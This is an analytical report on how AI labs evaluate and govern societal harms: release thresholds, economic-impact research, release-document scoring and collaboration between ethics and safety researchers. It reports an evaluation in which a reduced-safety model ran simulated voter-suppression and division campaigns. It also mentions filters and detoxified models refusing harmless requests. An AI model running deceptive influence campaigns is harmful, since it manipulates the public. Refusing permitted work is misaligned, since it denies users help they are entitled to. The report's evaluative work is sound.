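None of these bias and wellbeing tests falls under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Fable 5.1 card applies that policy to chemical and biological weapons, to misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and to AI that could greatly accelerate research in sensitive fields. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of a regular review of all its models, has a long chapter on misalignment, which describes a review that takes place before staff use a model internally.

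The lower biology threshold, CB-1, for example, covers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic had decided that scores above 0.80 on two long virology tasks would be notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company found it difficult to say with full confidence that the model had crossed CB-1, but treated it as if it had. It therefore applied classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive, controls on who can bypass those classifiers, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model.

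The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that the model fell short, partly because it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, but still restricted its use for advanced biology research. The model therefore has two names. Anyone can use Fable, while vetted people and organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, keeps this arrangement. Anthropic has not restricted the release of any version of Claude because of how it treats older applicants or lonely users.

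Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold still takes judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the November model had not reached CB-2, but complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". He wanted to know what score would have been high enough. Still, having a threshold makes it possible to argue about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has not published one for self-harm conversations, so nobody outside the company can say whether 60% was near the limit.

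The difference also shows in what the company is willing to give up. For both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it set its cybersecurity filters wider than necessary while it worked on their accuracy, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests from paying customers. Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance, such as those where a user gradually reveals that he wants to follow someone. In the card's summary, Anthropic reports this decline but names no change made in response. General protections also cover such conversations, and one slightly worse score may not justify more, but no rule required anyone to decide whether it did.

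Anthropic has set two levels for manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to meet European and Californian law, although manipulation is not one of the risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches the first level if it can automate more than half of the groundwork for an influence campaign that would normally need several skilled people. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, win people's trust, and change their beliefs over time without their noticing.

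To test this, Anthropic put a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training into simulated social media platforms. It had to run two multi-week campaigns, one to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and one to inflame divisions within a country, while the platforms banned some of its accounts. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, up from 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. Those scores were in the range for the second level.

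Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive. The model had scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish a capable model from a very capable one, and Claude had simulated the people being manipulated. Both points are fair, and Google DeepMind's experiments also suggest that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. The finished model, with its safety training, refused to run either campaign. Anthropic left the question open, continued to improve its protections and began work on a better test. This was less cautious than its response to uncertainty about biological weapons, when it assumed that the model was dangerous and applied the safeguards for that level. A biological attack could kill far more people far more quickly, which is a reason for more caution there.

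Anthropic asks governments to make a similar distinction. On its policy page, the company argues that the law should require developers to publish evaluations of catastrophic risk, and that developers of the most capable models should also bring in independent evaluators and disclose safety incidents. For emotional support, it says every AI company "should have rigorous pre-launch evaluations" and publish the results, but it does not propose comparable legal duties.

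### The Anthropic Institute and the Public Benefit Report

In March 2026 the Societal Impacts team joined the company's economists and the Frontier Red Team in the Anthropic Institute. Jack Clark leads the institute under the new title of Head of Public Benefit.

The arrangement could help because researchers who study dependence on chatbots now have the same boss as those who test whether Claude can break into computer networks, and Clark can raise both subjects with the other founders. The two teams could also work together to design a manipulation test with real participants, which Anthropic needs and which neither team is as well placed to design alone.

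The institute did not visibly change who decides on releases. It took over research teams, while the Responsible Scaling Policy stayed a separate process. Under the October 2024 revision of that policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on whether safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan became the Responsible Scaling Officer. He met every month with Deep Ganguli of the Societal Impacts team, so societal findings had an informal way to reach one of the most important people in a release decision before the institute existed. But he had no rule for when such a finding should delay a model, and the institute has not supplied one.

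Anthropic's own account of its progress gives societal harm a fairly small place. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of a planned annual series on how well it is doing, and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It measures progress against five aims:

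- solving the technical problems of AI safety
- making safety a universal practice backed by law
- strengthening democracy and global stability
- expanding prosperity and human flourishing
- sharing AI's benefits with everyone.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page describes the first aim as developing powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". That wording fits a pandemic much better than a biased loan decision. Discrimination and dependence could come under the last two aims, but both are about spreading benefits.

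The same emphasis appears in the foreword by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. She draws on interviews with 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, in which the company's researchers also asked what people feared. Her examples are a lawyer in India who began reading *Hamlet* and a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother. She promises "an honest accounting" of the company's work. For the harms in the four studies, that accounting could include how often Claude made a decision that a user should have made, whether that rate had fallen since December 2025, and what Anthropic had changed to reduce it.

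## Economic impact research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both employ economists to study how AI affects work. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework often left the study of such systemic impacts to outsiders, but the labs can see which tasks people give their models.

### How the Economic Index classifies a conversation

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which combines Clio, the company's tool for analysing conversations, with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks.

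Suppose Ewa, who runs a plumbing firm, asks Claude to write to a customer who has owed her money for two months.

1. A small Claude model checks whether the conversation relates to any occupation's tasks. Ewa's does.
2. Claude chooses the best of 12 broad headings, then the best of the narrower headings under it, and finally a single task. It works downwards like this because O\*NET has almost 20,000 tasks, too many to consider at once. Ewa's conversation might end up under notifying customers of overdue accounts.
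3. Software credits the conversation to the occupations that do this task. If three occupations share it, each gets a third of a conversation.
4. Claude decides which of five types of interaction best describes how Ewa worked with it.

Each type is either automation, in which Claude does the task with little human involvement, or augmentation, in which it helps a person do the task.

| Type | What Ewa might do | Group |
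|---|---|---|
| Directive | Ask for the letter and take the first draft | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Paste in each new error from her invoicing spreadsheet until Claude has fixed them all | Automation |
| Task iteration | Ask Claude to add that the customer has been loyal for ten years | Augmentation |
| Learning | Ask how interest on late payments works | Augmentation |
| Validation | Write the letter herself and ask Claude to check it | Augmentation |

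Anthropic's staff checked samples of 150 conversations. They found the chosen task acceptable in 86% of cases and agreed with the type of interaction in 90.7%. The line between automation and augmentation is still blurry. In a June report, for example, Anthropic (2026) counted asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual as a feedback loop, which is a form of automation. Under the 2025 definitions, it looks more like task iteration, which is a form of augmentation.

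A bigger weakness is that Clio cannot show whether Ewa sent the first draft unchanged or rewrote half of it. The Index also records her request as a debt collector's task, although she is not a debt collector. It would record the same task whether Claude's help eliminated a collector's job, saved Ewa an evening, or produced a letter she would otherwise never have sent.

### What the Index has found

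The first report covered a million conversations from one week in December 2024. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of use. In about 36% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. Augmentation made up 57% of conversations and automation 43%.

By February 2026, computing and mathematics accounted for 35% of Claude use, and 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks seen in Claude use, according to Anthropic (2026). The second figure counts every task seen in any report so far, so it can rise even if people use Claude no more widely than before. Augmentation was at 53%, PPC Land reported.

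These figures describe Claude's own app. Companies that build Claude into their software delegate more. In September 2025 Anthropic found that 77% of this business use was automation, compared with about half in the app. The business figure had fallen sharply by February 2026, but the drop may be weak evidence of how much work companies delegate. Much of this traffic now came from Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one separately. The Index's method was designed for chats, and its results have become harder to interpret as people give longer jobs to agents.

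In April 2026 Anthropic also began surveying users and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the US, and 38% of that group blamed AI. Respondents were more worried about junior colleagues, with over a third putting a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%.

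Survey respondents who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. They may be right, but the survey covered only regular Claude users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers. It probably missed people whose clients have replaced them with Claude, such as translators.

### OpenAI's three approaches

OpenAI started earlier than Anthropic, with a forecast called *GPTs are GPTs*, published in March 2023 by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania. They called a task "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it, with no loss of quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 rated the tasks in O\*NET by this rule. The researchers estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed,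 and about 19% had at least half.

Exposure to AI does not necessarily lead to job loss. If Claude halves the time a business owner spends on letters, she may dismiss her office assistant, or she may take on more customers and keep him. The annotators knew the models well but came from few of the occupations they rated. Handa and colleagues found less actual use in healthcare than the forecast implied, and more in science.

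OpenAI's current analysis, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), goes beyond exposure by sorting 921 occupations, covering 148 million US jobs, into those that face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. It allows for customers who want to deal with a person, work that needs someone to be accountable, and lower prices that increase demand. These additions are reasonable, but they require more guesswork than estimating how quickly a model can do a task.

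The second approach was to study how people use the models. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues, used software to classify messages so that no researcher had to read them. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Writing was the most common use at work, at about 40% of work messages. In two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. About 4% of all messages concerned programming, a far smaller share than among Claude's users, so neither company's data can represent the whole economy.

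In October 2026 OpenAI released newer, downloadable data with *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, which covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can match the figures to other economic statistics, for example to check whether bookkeepers' wages fell faster in countries where people use ChatGPT more for accounting. OpenAI also looked beyond its own product in *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork. It found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

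GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests whether AI models can do professional work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

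GDPval gives the most direct evidence of the three on whether a model could replace a worker's output, and OpenAI can run it before a release. But it tests only the capability layer. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas a real lawyer has to find out what the client wants and notice what is missing. A high score also does not show that employers will buy the model, though OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business use grew faster where GDPval scores had improved more.

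### The dispute over independence

Some of OpenAI's economists once belonged to its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted to publish more freely. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff to other teams. The economic researchers continued their research under the new chief economist, Chatterji, but no longer worked alongside colleagues assigned to assess OpenAI's readiness for AGI.

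In December 2025, Wired published a more serious accusation from four anonymous sources, who said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects and that this had contributed to at least two economic researchers leaving (Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). One was Cunningham, who left in September, the month his paper on ChatGPT came out. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

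OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the team's scope to include AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Wired reported that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. Neither response addresses the accusation that OpenAI held back unwelcome studies. A larger team can publish more studies and still withhold some, and outsiders cannot tell how many, if any, were withheld.

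OpenAI has published some findings that don't obviously serve its interests. GDPval's first results ranked a competitor's model ahead of OpenAI's, and the 2026 jobs framework identifies occupations at risk of automation. But OpenAI posted that framework under "Global Affairs", the heading it uses for policy news, as it did with *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), a study of people using AI for tasks outside their usual jobs. This raises the question of whether the economists or the policy staff choose which findings to emphasise.

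Anthropic has faced similar suspicion over a study of its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company was giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to junior staff. By August, the AI agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, puts the junior share of technical hires at 27% in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Anthropic tripled in size over the past year, so it was still adding technical jobs, mostly for experienced people.

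Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) recounts how outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing in the Guardian, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. The finding is bad news for graduates, but investors and customers can also take it as evidence that Claude can do a great deal of paid work, so it is hard to sort economic research into good and bad news for a lab. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on later interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found a similar pattern of few layoffs but less hiring. Those companies are Anthropic's customers, so they are not a neutral sample either.

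### Three possible economies in 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic published *What will our economic future look like?*, a model of how AI might change the US economy. Readers can choose how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it, how much work it does on its own, how much more productive it makes people, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. Anthropic describes three scenarios and does not say which is most likely.

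| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2030 | About as important as the internet | Able to do half of all knowledge work, though people still do most of it without AI | Does nearly all knowledge work alone |
| US economic output | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Workers' share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Workers' total income | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |

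Output is over $10 trillion higher in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, but workers as a group earn slightly less. The owners of capital, such as data centres and company shares, receive all of the difference. Knowledge workers earn over 10% less than they would without AI, while electricians and nurses earn more because demand for their work rises.

Anthropic also surveyed more than 10,000 Americans, and the typical person's expectations came close to the substantial scenario. Some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. The reviewers also pointed out that the model does not follow individual workers. It can estimate how many people need a new occupation, but it would miss a 55-year-old call centre worker who never finds another job.

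### Grants and policy proposals

Anthropic plans to use the model to decide which research to fund and to develop policy proposals. Its economics team says it aims to help policymakers and the public prepare (Anthropic's *Economics*). In autumn 2025, the company committed $10 million to expand its Economic Futures Program, which funds outside researchers and brings them together with policymakers. Anthropic says it is now investing $350 million in policy trials and partnerships with governments, non-profits and universities.

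In October 2025, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* presented nine groups of policy ideas from outside experts, matched to how severe the disruption might be. If the effects are mild, governments could pay employers about $10,000 a year for each trainee. If many people lose their jobs, governments could set up a programme to support and retrain workers displaced by AI, at an initial cost of about $700 million a year. In the most severe cases, a national fund could own part of the AI industry and share the returns with citizens.

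Anthropic said that taxes on the text AI models generate deserved serious study, even though they would reduce its own revenue, but it did not endorse them. Anton Korinek, one of the two economists who proposed studying these taxes, was then at the University of Virginia and on Anthropic's advisory council. By September 2026 he was leading the company's research on the economics of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). His move gave Anthropic a serious economist but left one fewer outside the company to criticise its work.

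None of these uses makes job losses a factor in release decisions. If GDPval showed that a new model could do most of an accountant's work, OpenAI's catastrophic-risk framework would not require the company to delay the model, raise its price or limit who could buy it. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 with its GDPval score, because employers would pay for the same ability that threatens accountants' jobs.

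### Who controls the pace

Anthropic argues that only governments can fully support workers through an economic transition. This is partly right, because a lab cannot pay unemployment benefits to millions of people or tax its competitors. Jack Clark told NPR that very fast growth would give governments far more money to help, and that policymakers "should get ready to spend". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 200 people, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, signed a letter in July 2026 calling on policymakers to prioritise research into AI's economic effects and create guardrails.

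Labs help decide how fast AI changes the economy, but in Anthropic's model, readers choose how capable AI will be in 2030 as if that were outside anyone's control. Anthropic has some control over it, because it decides what to train and when to sell it. A government that needs three years to set up a retraining programme could benefit from a slower schedule for training and releasing AI, as well as a larger budget.

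A lab acting alone would have limited influence. If Anthropic held back a model because it might eliminate bookkeeping jobs, employers could buy a similar one from OpenAI, and in the meantime customers would miss out on cheaper bookkeeping. Employers also decide how quickly to adopt AI and whether to use it to cut staff or to expand.

In Anthropic's June 2026 report, Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code than in the chat app, even when both ran the same class of model. People who wrote a blog post in the chat app typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while those using Claude Code typically gave a single instruction. Different kinds of users may choose each product, which could explain part of the gap. But if the design itself leads people to delegate more, Anthropic's product teams could use its economists' findings when deciding how often Claude should stop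 and consult a person.

Anthropic's safety rules may also affect employment indirectly. The company thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, and its Responsible Scaling Policy already has a threshold for AI that automates research. When a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic could also require an employment forecast and give it to governments before release, so that they have time to prepare for possible job losses.

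## What release documents and publication records show across the labs

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI choose which of their test results to publish, so their own studies may make their handling of societal harm look better than it is. Outside researchers have scored many developers' release documents on a common scale, and others have measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together.

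### What developers publish with a model

The broadest comparison comes from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model, along with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
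- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject for how much detail it gave. Suppose a pharmacy uses a lab's model to translate medicine labels. The model's release report scores 0 for unequal performance if it never mentions differences between languages, 1 if it says only that the lab checks for fairness across languages, and 2 if it gives accuracy figures, such as 96% in Spanish and 88% in Tagalog. To score 3, it must also explain how the lab ran the test and what the results might miss.

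Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders' evaluations. Companies' release reports averaged 0.56. Of the 186 release reports, 125 had nothing on bias and 171 had nothing on the people who label data and moderate content.

The gap between developers' and outsiders' scores comes partly from the method. Reuel and colleagues scored every release report on all seven subjects, so a report got a 0 for each subject it left out. They found the outside work by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a study of bias in Gemini did not get a 0 for ignoring carbon emissions. The developers' low scores are still informative on their own.

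About half of the results from outsiders concerned sensitive content. None concerned data and moderation labour, a gap outsiders can't fill because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

The table gives the average scores for release reports from the three labs. It covers 15 releases from Google, 17 from OpenAI and nine from Anthropic.

| Subject | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
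|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Sensitive content | 2.00 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Unequal performance | 1.33 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Environmental costs | 1.13 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Financial costs | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **1.30** | **0.74** | **0.51** |

Google had the highest average of any developer in the study. Anthropic's average was low in large part because it published almost nothing on the last four subjects. On the first three subjects alone, the averages are 1.78 for Google, 1.31 for OpenAI and 1.07 for Anthropic. The order is the same, but Anthropic is not as far behind.

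Reporting on bias and the environment became less detailed over time. Meta, for example, published detailed bias evaluations with its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely with its most recent release, and Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Environmental reporting continued to fall, but the average score across all subjects and developers rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, and the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. These rises may not last, because the third quarter had only 11 releases and different developers release models in different quarters.

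Some evaluation results appear long after a model's launch. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, too late to help customers who had already chosen the model.

### Why bias gets less attention

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations, five of them at companies. One of the five, who works on model design in the United States, said that bias gets reasonable attention but is not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". This person also said that companies often run evaluations only if the results help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

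The same interviewee said that sensitive content, by contrast, gets "very intensive evaluation", especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic. A university researcher said that companies worry more about toxic output than about bias because they see toxic output as a threat to their reputation. Someone at a Canadian company said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing.

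These comments describe motives, which release documents rarely reveal. But the interviewees were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the person who spoke of downplaying bias worked at one of the three labs. Five company employees, found through the researchers' own contacts and referrals, are also too few to represent the industry.

### What the scores leave out

The scale measures how much detail a developer publishes, not whether the test was good or whether anyone used the result. Anthropic would get credit for publishing its scores on the bias test BBQ, even though that test now reveals little about its models. A lab would score 0 if it cancelled a launch because of a bias test but kept the result private.

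Reuel and colleagues also left out effects on people and society that vary with how people use a model, such as dependence, loss of trust and changes in employment. Anthropic's economic research and OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance therefore could not raise the labs' scores. Reuel and colleagues stopped collecting data in October 2025, so the scores don't cover any 2026 system cards.

The scores are therefore good evidence of what customers and regulators can learn when a model comes out, but much weaker evidence of what the people who approve releases know.

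### Which harms the catastrophic-risk frameworks cover

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the catastrophic-risk frameworks of twelve companies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the frameworks covered two to four kinds of risk, chosen from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

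Only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four kinds of risk. Manipulation is the closest of the four to a societal harm, and Google DeepMind includes it only when the damage would be severe. Stelling and colleagues did not expect companies to cover bias, emotional dependence or job losses, so companies lost no marks for leaving them out.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left out certain risks. OpenAI published criteria for including a risk but did not explain why the risks it left out, such as persuasion, fail to meet them.

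The frameworks also have no good way to incorporate unexpected harms. Every company scored 10% or less on committing to look for unknown kinds of risk.

Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, the reverse of their order for societal reporting. Google DeepMind lost marks because its framework often uses wording that leaves the company free to decide later. Three labs are too few to show that making firm commitments on catastrophic risk makes a lab less open about societal harm. The two studies also measured different things, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. But a lab that does well on one kind of risk does not necessarily do well on the other.

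### How separate the two research fields are

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among ethics and safety researchers stay within one field. If the two groups rarely work together anywhere, finding them on separate tracks inside a lab would be less surprising. Roytburg and Miller counted two researchers as collaborators if they had written a paper together, and included only the 4,564 researchers, out of 20,690, who had at least two papers in their collection.

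They also reported that 73.5% of the links involving a safety researcher led to another safety researcher, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher led to another ethics researcher. The three percentages imply that out of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers, and 169 join one of each.

This does not account for people who work in both fields, although Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these researchers as mixed. They seem to have either excluded mixed researchers from the calculation or assigned each one to a single field. Either way, the 83.1% figure would make the fields look more divided than they are.

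Another of their measures shows a smaller divide. A safety researcher can be linked to a given ethics researcher within five co-authorship steps in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% if the field labels were random. But two ethics researchers can be linked within five steps in only 15.0% of cases, so by this measure ethics researchers are as distant from each other as they are from safety researchers.

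Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an AI model to score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, on how seriously they discussed the other field's positions and how far they combined the two fields' ideas. Of these papers, 95.4% scored low on both measures. Of the other 163, 72 drew on both fields without discussing their disagreements, 59 combined their ideas and dealt with the disagreements, and 32 mainly attacked the other field.

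Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the largest group "disengagement", which suggests a deliberate choice, but many of these papers may have had no reason to discuss the other field. A paper on how a robot copes with faulty sensors, for example, does not need a section on discrimination in hiring. The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. They then read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher agreement they finally reported is not an independent check.

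AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on several of the same problems, including poor benchmarks, undisclosed training data and how to teach a model human values. Both also want to explain a model's decisions, though for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want a rejected loan applicant to know what she could change, while a safety researcher may want to check the model for deception.

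Some problems arise only where the fields overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work showing that methods for making a model less toxic can also bias it against marginalised groups. For example, a model trained to avoid abuse might refuse harmless questions from gay teenagers, because abusive messages often mention gay people. If separate teams in a lab measure toxicity and bias, each needs to know what the other has changed.

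### Why authorship is only indirect evidence about labs

None of these figures shows how a company decides to release a model. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and companies' technical reports, where labs publish much of their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints from safety labs, but papers cannot show who attended a launch review.

People can also influence a decision without co-writing a paper. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, for example, passes its findings on misuse to the staff who enforce the rules.

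Jointly authored research came before one formal change, Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation, but the company may have supported that research because it already considered manipulation important.

### Why so few researchers study people

Many societal harms become visible only when researchers study users. *Studying People to Study AI*, by Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), investigated why such studies are rare. The team surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork.

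Researchers from every background thought such work deserved a larger place than it had in their own practice. Those with a technical background saw less advantage in it than sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. Some distrusted small interview studies or knew little about running them. Others had practical objections to research with people, including badly designed trials and models that change before a trial ends.

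Time was the most serious obstacle, followed by money and access to participants. One interviewee designed a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI but gave it up after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000.

Purely technical tests have problems too. An interviewee from industry complained that researchers score models from 0 to 100 and treat the result as a measure of goodness, when it is "literally a number we decided".

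These findings apply only partly to the three labs. About 71% of survey respondents worked at universities, and only one interviewee worked in industry. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have run large studies with people, so money and access are smaller obstacles for them than the short time between releases.

### Low priority, or poor measures and legal risk

Developers may publish little about societal harm because they consider it unimportant. They may also lack reliable measures, or worry that a bad result will damage their reputation or be used against them in a lawsuit.

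Environmental reporting is the clearest evidence that sociotechnical evaluation is a low priority for developers. They used to publish energy use and emissions in some detail, then largely stopped, although they could still measure them. Bias reporting offers similar evidence. The collection that Reuel and colleagues assembled includes 465 results on bias from outside researchers, who lacked the access that developers have. Those tests may be imperfect, but a developer could run them and publish the scores.

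Companies have set thresholds for catastrophic risk despite poor measures, and improved their tests later. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because most relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The companies could also have set thresholds for bias and improved those tests later, though the danger of a mass-casualty attack is a stronger reason to act on a rough measure.

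Poor measures better explain why nearly all developers published very little on privacy and labour conditions. Release reports from non-profits averaged 0.56, the same as those from companies, so commercial motives cannot explain everything, though non-profits also have fewer staff to run tests.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company could therefore face such a fine for exceeding a limit on bias only if its framework included that limit, which gives developers a reason to be careful about what they promise. Fear of legal trouble doesn't always keep companies from publishing bad results. OpenAI published worse scores for emotional reliance in November 2025 while it was defending a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

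Low priority and legal risk can also reinforce each other, since a company has little reason to pay for a test if the result can only cause it trouble. Reuel and colleagues suggest protecting developers from legal consequences when they report problems in good faith. If legislators added this protection and companies still published little about bias, fear of lawsuits would no longer be a convincing reason.
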